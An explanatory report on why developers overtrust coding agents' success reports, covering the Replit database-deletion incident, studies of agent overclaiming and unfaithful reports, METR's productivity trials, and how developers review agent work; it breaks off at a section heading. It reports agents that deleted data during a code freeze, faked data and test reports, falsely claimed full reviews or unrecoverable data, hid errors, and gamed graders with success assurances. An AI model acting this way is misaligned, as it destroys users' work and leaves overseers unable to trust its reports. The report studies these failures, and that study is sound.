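# Developer overtrust in coding agents' success reports and the hidden defects that accumulate

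## Agent reports, code review and misplaced trust

A coding agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a programming task by editing files and running commands. When it stops, it writes a success report, a statement of what it did and whether it worked. Developers who hand over larger tasks see less of the work, so more of what they believe about their software comes from the report. Overtrust means relying on a report more than its accuracy warrants. It lets in hidden defects, which are bugs, security flaws or design faults in a project's code that nobody has noticed.

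### The Replit incident

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin spent nine days building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a company whose users make software by describing it. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for businesses that sell software by subscription, and the app was to serve a database of business contacts. He had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes, but the agent ran commands that emptied the live database. SaaStr reported that 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles were lost, after eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July in a post that NDTV reproduced, called it "unacceptable", and promised a refund and a postmortem.

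The agent had also misreported its work at least twice. Shortly before the deletion was discovered, Lemkin complained that it "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports" and gave false accounts of a unit test, a small program that checks one piece of code. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the complaint to 17 July, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) dates it to 18 July. After the deletion, the agent wrote that the data could not be recovered by a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. This was wrong, as Lemkin posted on 19 July that the rollback had worked, although Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual.

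Most of the public evidence consists of Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The Stack was sceptical because Lemkin never published his full prompts, "production" overstated the status of a quickly made test project, and Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback covers database changes. These are fair points about the scale of the disaster, but the agent still made a false statement about recovery, and Lemkin believed it. He conceded as much to Fortune, saying that with hindsight "I would have challenged that".

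The agent's later messages, in which it said it had "panicked", deserve the same caution as its earlier ones. A model wrote them in reply to an angry user, so they are poor evidence of what went wrong. The documented causes are that development and live use shared a single database, according to SaaStr, and that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to Masad. On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could now consult its documentation and that a new database screen separates development from production more clearly.

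### One change from prompt to release

Professional teams put more steps between an agent and the live system than Lemkin did. Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to give customers 10% off orders over $40. The prompt is the last part of the process that the developer knows completely. The developer can see how the agent interpreted it only from the results.

As an agent searches, reads and edits a project's files, a developer can watch its commands, or afterwards open the diff, the line-by-line listing of what the change adds and removes. The diff doesn't show which files the agent left unread, so the developer usually relies on the agent's own report for that. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate such reports are. The study gave twelve models review jobs, such as a security audit of a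 billing service, and compared each final response with the record of what the agent had opened. Each model could take in all the files at once, and reading a single line of a file was enough for it to count. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's response either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything. These were reading tasks, and the rates may not carry over to writing a discount feature, but a developer who asks an agent whether it has checked every place that computes a price is asking for the same kind of report.

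Next the agent runs the project's tests, often including some it has just written. Here a person can see a good deal: the test log is there to open, and anyone can run the tests again. Replit's documentation describes a preview in which the user watches the agent's cursor click through the app before the agent summarises what it found. What the tests leave out is harder to spot. Suppose the agent has written this:

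```python
def order_total(prices):
    """Take 10% off orders over $40."""
    return sum(p * 0.9 if p > 40 else p for p in prices)

def test_discount():
    assert order_total([50]) == 45

def test_no_discount():
    assert order_total([30]) == 30
```

Both tests pass, but the first sentence of the report "Added the 10% discount for orders over $40. All tests pass." is false. The code discounts each *item* over $40, whereas the shop wanted to discount each *order* over $40. A customer who buys two $30 lamps is charged $60 instead of $54. The tests miss this because each uses a basket with only one item, for which the two rules give the same result. Columbia DAPLab, a research group that built more than fifteen applications with five coding tools, gives this confusion as an example of how agents mishandle business rules. It also found that agents repeatedly wrote code that suppresses errors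 and continues running, so that the application seems to work.

In a talk written up as AI Engineer's *The Three Pillars of Autonomy* (2025), Replit's Michele Catasta said that internal evaluations had found more than 30% of individual features broken when the agent first connected them. Catasta calls these "painted doors", meaning buttons that do nothing or screens that display made-up data. The talk gives no sample size, so the figure is rough, though a vendor has little reason to exaggerate it. Replit also used the figure to argue for having the agent test its own work in the running application.

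A developer who was busy elsewhere first learns of a change from the agent's success report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 such reports from real conversations between developers and agents, and found that 162 of them (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's own records supported. An unsupported claim can still be true, so this figure doesn't measure how often the work itself was broken. In one case from the same collection of conversations, a developer complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist in time, but the routine this code called discarded every instruction because each began with a comment. The developer discovered the fix had failed when they restarted the server and got the same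 errors.

The agent submits its change as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone can review and add to the project. It generally writes the description too, "without human oversight", according to *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), so the success report reaches people who never saw the original session. Some agents now attach visual evidence as well. Replit's cloud agent adds screenshots and video of the running app, according to Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes*. These are better evidence than a written claim, but a screenshot of a $50 lamp selling for $45 would look correct even if the code behind it had a defect.

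A reviewer has the diff, the description and the test results, and can run the code. To learn whether the agent ever tried a basket with two lamps, or which version of the code its tests ran against, the reviewer must rely on the report or dig through the session's records. Anyone who works an example by hand can see the error in the discount code from the diff, but the comment above the faulty line restates the rule correctly and the tests pass. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treat test results as a guarantee that code is correct, partly because agent-written code is hard to review.

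Merging accepts the pull request into the project's main code. The discount function then looks like any other, and the next developer or agent will build on it. Once the code is released to customers, error logs and complaints start to provide evidence of defects. But a $6 overcharge raises no error, so somebody has to find it by checking the arithmetic on a receipt.

### Why reports may lean towards good news

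Companies train language models partly by having people compare answers and making the preferred kind more likely. People tend to prefer agreeable answers, so models pick up sycophancy, a tendency to produce what pleases, and a confident "done" pleases developers. Automated graders can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues warn that a grader that credits claims of success without checking the records rewards the report instead of the work. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a program that simulates software environments, which learned to insert assurances of success into its simulated output and so earned higher scores without becoming more accurate. Smyth and colleagues use "sycophancy" only for echoing an opinion the user has voiced, and since their prompts voiced none, they treat overclaiming as a separate failing. Both studies measured reports and not the training behind them, so training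 remains only a plausible explanation for overclaiming. The differences between models suggest that the habit is not fixed. Among incomplete reviews, Qwen3.8-27B explicitly claimed full coverage 73.7% of the time and Grok-4.6 only 9.8%, although Grok-4.6 more often left the gap unmentioned.

A wrong report may equally be an honest error. The agent's statement about the rollback was bad news, so missing documentation explains it better than a wish for approval. An agent that misreads a log or tests an old copy of the code can write "all tests pass" in the same words and tone as one whose training has biased it towards good news. The cause hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to check the report, but it matters a lot to whoever has to fix the agent, because better documentation corrects errors caused by missing information but doesn't fix a badly designed reward.

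### Automation bias and justified reliance

Psychologists who study pilots and control-room operators encountered this problem decades before coding agents existed. People monitor a usually reliable machine less, so they miss its rare failures. Psychologists call this automation bias, though some reserve that term for following a machine's bad advice and call the reduced monitoring "complacency". In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers handle several tasks in a simulated flight while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it kept changing. They caught nearly all of the failures when watching the gauges was their only task. A developer who answers email while an agent works is closer to the volunteers who had several tasks.

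Software probably makes the effect worse. An engine failure becomes obvious before long, but a hidden defect may go unnoticed for a year, and until it is found the developer has every reason to count the agent's report as a good one. The developer then remembers the agent's record as better than it is, and reads the next report less carefully.

Still, checking less is often the right decision. Let *p* be the chance that a report is wrong in a way that matters, *q* the chance that a check would reveal it, *L* the cost if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

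*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose one report in ten is wrong, a check catches eight errors in ten, and checking takes 15 minutes. In a throwaway prototype, where a bug takes half an hour to fix, the check saves an average of 2.4 minutes, less time than it takes. In a billing system, where the same bug takes a 40-hour week of refunds and repairs, it saves more than three hours. A developer therefore has good reason to rely on the agent's report for the prototype, but skipping the check on the billing system is overtrust if the developer does it because they think errors are rarer or quicker to fix than they are.

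All four quantities are hard to judge. Yang and colleagues offer one figure for the low end of *L*. When a user challenged a false claim, resolving it took on average 4.3 more user messages and 12.71 minutes of the agent's time, not counting the user's own reading and thinking. Nobody has a comparable average for errors that go unchallenged. Developers' own estimates of what they gain are doubtful, since METR, a research non-profit, found that experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI tools while believing they were faster. Fortune (2026) notes that some coders let Anthropic's Claude Code act with fewer requests for permission, partly because it saves time, which is apparent the same day, unlike *p* and *L*.

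Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the user. Catasta's work at Replit started from the premise that its customers cannot evaluate technical decisions, which in the terms above means a low *q* and a high *c*. Such users may be right that checking the work themselves is hardly worth the trouble, but that means someone or something else has to check it, not that they should believe the report.

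Behaviour alone cannot establish overtrust. A developer who merges a change without comment may have weighed the risk correctly or may not have considered it at all. Telling which requires knowing something about how accurate the reports are and how much harm the errors do. Lemkin's case is easier to settle than most because a whole database was at stake and looking up rollback in the quick-start guide would have taken him a few minutes. Even a one-in-twenty chance that the agent was wrong was reason enough to look.

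## METR's trials of perceived and measured speed

Few developers time comparable work with and without an agent, so most judge by feel how much time it saves them. METR tested that judgment in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants were slower with AI but believed they were faster. The gap between perceived and measured speed is of more lasting interest than the slowdown itself, because the tools are long out of date and researchers rarely collect both measures from the same people on the same work.

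### The early-2025 trial

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour for work they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features.

Each developer listed tasks, splitting up any that would take more than about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task, allowing it on 136 and forbidding it on 110. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Developers recorded their screens, sent each change through the project's usual review, and logged their working time before and after that review. In studies that count output, AI can seem to raise productivity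 because developers write longer code or split one change into several. METR avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks in advance.

Developers mostly used AI through Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and coding agent, usually running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They used the agent on 55% of the tasks that allowed AI. The trial therefore covers a mix of agent work, chat and autocomplete, on tasks short enough for a person to follow closely.

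On average, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20% across all their tasks. According to the logs, it had increased their time by 19%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, that means a forecast of 76 minutes, a later estimate of 80 minutes and an actual time of 119 minutes. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%, even though METR offered them money for accurate answers.

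### How METR calculated the slowdown

A plain comparison of average times would have overstated the effect. Tasks with AI took 34% longer on that measure, but chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the rest. METR corrected for this by fitting the equation

log *T* = *a* + *b* × *AI* + *d* × log *F* + error.

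*T* is the logged time, *AI* is 1 if the task permitted AI and 0 if it forbade it, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for the task's difficulty. Developers made their forecasts before tasks were randomly assigned, so the assignment could not have influenced the forecasts. The number *b* is the effect of permitting AI on the logarithm of the time, for tasks of equal forecast difficulty. A *b* of 0.174 multiplies the time by *e* to the power 0.174, or 1.19, which is the 19% slowdown. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39%, so the true average effect could have been negligible or about twice the headline figure.

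Errors in the developers' timekeeping don't seem to explain the result. Where METR could compare screen recordings with the developers' own logs, the recordings gave a slowdown of 25% and the logs gave 24%. About 12% of tasks had not been through review when the study ended, and METR filled in the missing time with an average. Adding an hour to the unreviewed tasks in one group and nothing to those in the other, a far bigger difference than any METR observed, still left a slowdown of 14% to 23%.

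The trial is much weaker evidence about any one developer than about the group. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, but each completed only a handful of tasks under each condition. In the LessWrong discussion *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant reports that METR's range for their own work ran from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup. A developer from the trial who insists that AI made them faster may well be right.

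### Where the time went

METR staff labelled what developers were doing in screen recordings at intervals of about ten seconds. After they discarded faulty recordings, 84 hours remained. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible on screen. On tasks that permitted AI, they spent about 4% of their time waiting and about 9% reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work.

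Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. When they rejected one, they either tried another prompt or gave up and restored the old code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing everything away and writing the solution by hand. All the developers said they had to modify the code they accepted, and 56% said they often made major changes. Three quarters said they read every line.

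The LessWrong participant also reports losing time to social media, a loss that a time log can easily miss. They would open it while a prompt ran and stay there long after the answer arrived, though they did this less during the trial than in ordinary work.

### Possible causes

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI help added little. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI's output was unreliable. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay to support older data. Finally, over-optimism probably kept developers using AI on tasks where it slowed them down, since using it was optional.

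The evidence for these causes is suggestive at best, because dividing 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves little data in each. Familiarity is one of the better-supported causes. Developers lost more time on the kinds of task they rated themselves expert in, while one developer using Git hooks for the first time estimated that AI had saved three hours.

METR found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors with AI allowed and with AI forbidden were still 24% slower when it was allowed, so an unfamiliar editor did not cause the slowdown. Developers mostly used the best models of the time. In 54 recordings of tasks that forbade AI, METR found three cases of someone using it anyway. The result also did not depend on abandoned tasks, how METR measured time or which equation it fitted.

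The other nine remain open, and sceptics of the trial have most reason to raise lack of practice. Fewer than half the developers had used Cursor before. The developers' results did not improve over their first 50 hours of use, but the one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI. Cursor may take a long time to learn, this developer may have become slower at working without it, or the result may be due to chance.

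Developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. Some said that AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Similarly, a survey of 2,898 engineers in *Beyond the Commit* (2026) found that 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, although around 60% reported saving less than an hour with it. But METR asked developers about time, so a preference for easier work better explains why they kept using AI than why they thought it had saved them 20% of their time.

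The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times under both conditions. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks for which they predicted the largest savings. But they misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed. This is hard to learn from experience because developers rarely do the same task both with and without AI and compare the times. Less typing may also feel like less time, although METR did not test this.

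### Earlier trials that found speedups

Most earlier randomised trials had found that AI helped. In 2023 Sida Peng and colleagues hired freelancers to write a basic web server, and those with Copilot took 56% less time. A 2024 trial at Google by Elise Paradis and colleagues found that AI cut the time taken by 21%. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments in which professional developers with access to AI produced 26% more.

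Becker and colleagues argue that these results are compatible with theirs. Peng's participants wrote a standard exercise from scratch, one that had probably appeared many times in the AI's training data, and they could see the automatic tests their code had to pass. A maintainer of a ten-year-old project has none of those advantages. Cui's participants were doing their real jobs, but the study counted pull requests, and that count can rise because people submit smaller ones. Other field experiments have had mixed results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists some that found no significant change in merged pull requests and one that found an increase.

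Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, conjecture that AI speeds up work on new code but helps less on mature projects, or even slows people down. This fits the contrast between Peng's web server and METR's old projects, but those trials also differed in participants, tools and what they measured. Michels and colleagues found no study designed to compare new code with old.

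Peng's trial also shows that developers can underestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that its participants guessed Copilot had made them about 35% more productive. In fact they finished in 44% of the time it took without Copilot, which is more than twice the speed. They underestimated a large gain on a short, self-contained exercise, whereas developers doing messy work in familiar code reported a gain that did not exist.

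Reviews of the wider literature suggest that optimism is the more common error. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found that studies of developers' perceptions are largely positive, while objective measurements include many more neutral and negative results. However, they counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, and a typical study used about five, so the perceptions and the measurements often concern different things.

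### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It covered 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the original trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took 4% less time for the 47 newcomers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

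In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call these figures an unreliable signal, though they look like a modest gain, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some refused to join. These were probably the people who expected most from AI, so their absence makes it look less useful than it was. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand, which also understates the benefit. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

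In METR's first trial, developers who expected AI to help were wrong about its average effect, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of a large gain. But they correctly identified the tasks AI suited best, and those are the missing tasks, which is a reason to accept this argument.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both kinds of selection worse because participants were compensated less for the inconvenience of working without AI. Some participants then left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the longest, unaided work would look faster than it was, and the results would again understate the benefit of AI.

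Timekeeping could bias the result in either direction. A developer with several agents running might start one and work on an unrelated job for half an hour before returning. Logging the whole half hour makes AI look too slow, while logging only the minutes spent on prompts makes it look too fast, particularly if switching between jobs disrupts the other work. The design also measures tasks one at a time, so it may miss gains from running agents in parallel.

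Some developers said that AI changed the quality of their finished work, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. Extra tests take time, so comparing only hours would understate AI's benefit when it led developers to write more tests and overstate it when they settled for worse code.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that developers in early 2026 were likely gaining more from AI than they had a year before. It describes its data as only very weak evidence of how much more. The results don't help settle the conjecture about new and mature code. The newcomers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, yet their estimated gain was smaller than the returning developers'. The intervals are so wide, and so many tasks are missing, that this difference may not be real.

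### Speed and value in the 2026 survey

Surveys are cheaper than trials and don't require anyone to give up AI. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked, in three different wordings, how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

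Someone can give both answers without contradicting themselves, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests, both before and after adopting AI. Each document takes an hour with or without AI, while each pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| | Time for each before AI | Completed per day before AI | Time for each with AI | Completed per day with AI |
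|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 hour | 4 | 1 hour | 4 |
| Pull requests | 5 hours | 0.8 | 1 hour | 4 |

The new day's work would have taken 24 hours before AI, so the engineer can truthfully report being three times as fast. The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours, a speedup of only 1.67 times. The gain in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which rewards a balance of both, it rises from 1.79 to 4, or 2.24 times. Much of the threefold speedup comes from pull requests that are worth one hour of the engineer's time but not five. METR calls a job that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task".

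The calculation assumes that people know how much time AI saves on each kind of work, which the developers in the 2025 trial did not. Someone who moves to tasks on which AI only appears to help can gain less value than the speedup on their old work would suggest, or none. Their company may gain even less. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that, across 718 firms, slower code review absorbed part of the benefit of faster coding.

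The survey sample was far from random, as only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied and many other respondents came from its staff's professional networks. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the 2025 result, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

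Respondents also put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's trial participants were doing most of their tasks and taking longer over them with AI. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so the discrepancy does not prove that its respondents misremembered. Subtracting METR's gap of roughly 40 percentage points would not correct the threefold speedup either, because that gap came from 16 people using older tools.

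To avoid relying on people's memories, METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same results, and METR divided this by the time the person had been active. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as soft upper limits, because staff mostly used Claude Code where they expected it to do well and sometimes on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Several of the staff also estimated their own savings for a few days, and all their figures were below the calculated ones. The model tended to overestimate how long people would take, so this gap doesn't show that the staff were underrating AI.

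The method can also miss time lost to hidden defects. METR told the model to count a task as successful if the user moved on without complaint, so a task would count toward the time saved even if the developer had moved on because they believed a false success report. Time spent tracking down the bug later would appear in the transcripts only if the same person used Claude Code to do it, and even then the model would judge that session separately.

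### From misjudged speed to misjudged quality

METR's 2025 trial measured time but did not follow the merged changes to see how many defects came to light later. Writers on overtrust often cite it because developers who can't tell whether AI is speeding them up may also be unable to tell whether its code is any good.

The trial's evidence on quality is mildly reassuring. METR thought the pull requests from the two groups looked similar. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes made with AI allowed and 9 minutes on the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewers on strict projects would probably have noticed a large drop in quality, but they could not have reported the faults they missed, so this evidence is little help in estimating hidden defects.

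The developers' behaviour was also close to the opposite of overtrust. They threw away more than half of the AI's output, and most of them read every line. They misjudged how long the whole process took, but they were quite suspicious of each piece of code, and that suspicion caused some of the slowdown. If they had merged the AI's first attempts unread, they would have saved review time and the trial might have shown a speedup, with the resulting bugs appearing months later. A speedup in a later trial could therefore come from better agents or from less careful developers, and recorded hours alone would not show which.

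A failed test or a colleague's objection can correct a developer's mistaken belief about code quality, but nothing in a normal working day shows how long a task would have taken without AI. Developers are therefore probably better at judging quality than speed, at least when faults are visible. When defects are hidden, developers don't get that correction, and their confidence in the code may be as poorly founded as the belief in the 20% saving.

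More recent studies have compared belief with outcome without repeating METR's test. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compared survey answers with records from code editors. It found that 82.3% of respondents thought AI had made them more productive, and that AI users' monthly typing had grown faster than non-users'. However, typing more is a poor measure of productivity, and people had chosen for themselves whether to use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot that randomly gave participants one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, for eight hours of work on making a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Giving everyone AI avoids the refusals that undermined the earlier follow-up, but it leaves no unaided group against which to check beliefs about AI's overall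 benefit.

Two experiments on how well people understand AI-written code are closer to the question of quality, and their participants judged themselves more accurately than METR's did. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), participants who thought they understood their code generally did better on questions about it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), self-rated understanding was related to how quickly people found planted faults. Both results compare participants with one another, and self-ratings can put people in the right order even if the whole group overrates its understanding. Similarly, METR's developers knew which tasks would take longest but were wrong about whether AI was saving them time.

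## How developers check an agent's work

Most developers in METR's trial read every line of AI code they accepted. Heavy users of agents have far more code to read, and many have found quicker ways to decide whether to accept it. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 17 people, 12 of whom used agents every day, about what they did before, during and after an agent's run.

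### Four kinds of oversight

Some developers began overseeing the agent before they gave it a task. They wrote standing instructions into a file that the agent reads, barred it from using certain code libraries, or listed things it must never delete. One called the instruction file "the most important asset". Others left every setting at its default. Several felt they had little control over the agent anyway, and one was using an agent that another team had chosen and configured.

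Developers then planned the work with the agent, breaking large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. One wrote the crucial lines of code when the agent repeatedly failed to produce what was needed. The hard part was knowing how much detail to give the agent. One developer imagined asking for a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent would write code that stops at T but leave out the setting it needs for how long the stop lasts.

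In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, few developers watched the agent while it worked. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent halfway was unreliable, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. The researchers suspect that watching seemed unnecessary because these developers gave their agents small, quick tasks.

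Interviewees talked most about reviewing the finished work, and how carefully they did it depended on the job. One read and approved every line that went into a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo. Developers found the agent's code slow to read because they had not written it, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When they asked the agent for a correction, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

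### Shortcuts in place of reading code

Developers coped by checking something easier than the code. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others skimmed function names or the agent's closing summary for anything odd. Some trusted the agent when the work was unfamiliar to them. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and it all "looked legit". Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when the answers agreed.

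Many also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer told the agent to run the tests and show the results, because results are easier to review than code. Another argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product manager wanted. The argument is reasonable, but few sets of tests meet that condition, and the shop's discount tests in the earlier example did not.

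The agent writes the plan, the summary and often the tests, so a developer who relies on them is still relying on the agent's account of its own work. Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because agents produce more output than anyone can inspect. In the earlier inequality, a shortcut lowers *c*, the effort a check takes, but it may lower *q*, the chance of catching an error, by even more.

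Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, and most of the 17 had generous budgets for AI use. Interviews with so few people can show that some developers take a shortcut, but not how common it is.

### Reviewing code and approving actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey of 203 users of coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. To review an agent's code, 63% compared the output with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs and 38% relied on automated tests. Relying on tests may therefore be less common than the interviews suggest, although this question did not cover whether respondents considered passing tests sufficient.

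Sixty-nine percent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with agent-written code. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 41% said they often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

Agents also ask for permission to act during a task, such as to run a command, read a file or use the internet. These actions can do harm that doesn't appear in a diff. For example, a command can empty a database, as in Lemkin's case, without changing any code. Yet only 20% of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, and 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. 21% often did so when agents asked to read passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% when agents asked to use the internet or connected tools.

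Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not reliably careful about approving its actions. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review.

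Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of this group, 70% often approved some action this way, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Perhaps experienced users prefer to watch the agent and interrupt it, which 57% of all respondents said they did. Some people may still worry, because developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm were also quicker to approve six of the seven types of action.

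Approving an action without checking it closely isn't always overtrust, since many actions are harmless. The survey did not ask whether respondents had allowed their agents to run routine commands without approval. Respondents may also have described themselves as more careful than they are. GitHub's pull request records are a better guide to how often anyone reviews a change.

### Close control by experienced developers

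Other research found more careful behaviour. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 professionals work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 more. All 13 controlled the work in some way. Of the 11 who were building something new, most wrote the plan themselves, and the others revised the agent's draft or had the agent polish their own. Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change the agent made. The survey respondents said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time.

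The nine who reviewed everything were all working in areas they knew well. Three others were working on unfamiliar tasks and let the agent lead, without necessarily reading its code. They were still suspicious. Two refused to let the agent install extra software packages, and the third stepped through the running program with a debugger to find out why the agent's code misbehaved. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees also deferred to the agent when they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Developers may therefore read the least of an agent's code on tasks where they would find mistakes hardest to spot, and where nobody else on the project may be able to spot them either.

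Huang and colleagues recruited most of the 13 participants through personal contacts and had them think aloud on a video call, which probably encouraged them to be thorough. The observations are still evidence against the idea that professionals routinely accept whatever an agent produces. They are also consistent with the finding about actions, because a developer can plan closely and read every diff but approve commands after only a glance.

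### Fixes that pass tests but fail review

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR examined how far passing tests can stand in for a reviewer's judgment. The study drew on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects that researchers use to compare AI models. An automated grader runs tests on each proposed fix and marks it as a pass or a fail. Four maintainers, who decide what their projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the grader.

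The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before, without being told which fixes were written by humans and which by AI. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, so reviewers are inconsistent too. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its fixes (34 ÷ 68). Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests.

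Maintainers could reject a fix because it did not solve the problem, broke other code, or was badly written, so rejecting half the fixes doesn't mean that half were wrong. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many rejections were for functional errors. Only these errors and the cases of broken code are direct evidence against treating tests as proof of correctness. Badly written code may work today but cause trouble when somebody has to change it.

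The study gave each agent one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after a review. This made the agents look worse than they would in practice. However, METR also told maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the agents look better. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. METR found only weak evidence that the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was widening, and that evidence disappeared when it looked only at the leading model of each period.

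Tests can also reject good code. Maintainers reviewed failed fixes for 27 of the problems and found one problem where the grader had failed a valid fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from a pull request can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. A false failure wastes time but draws attention to the code, whereas a developer who trusts the tests has no reason to look again after a false pass.

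### When one agent writes both code and tests

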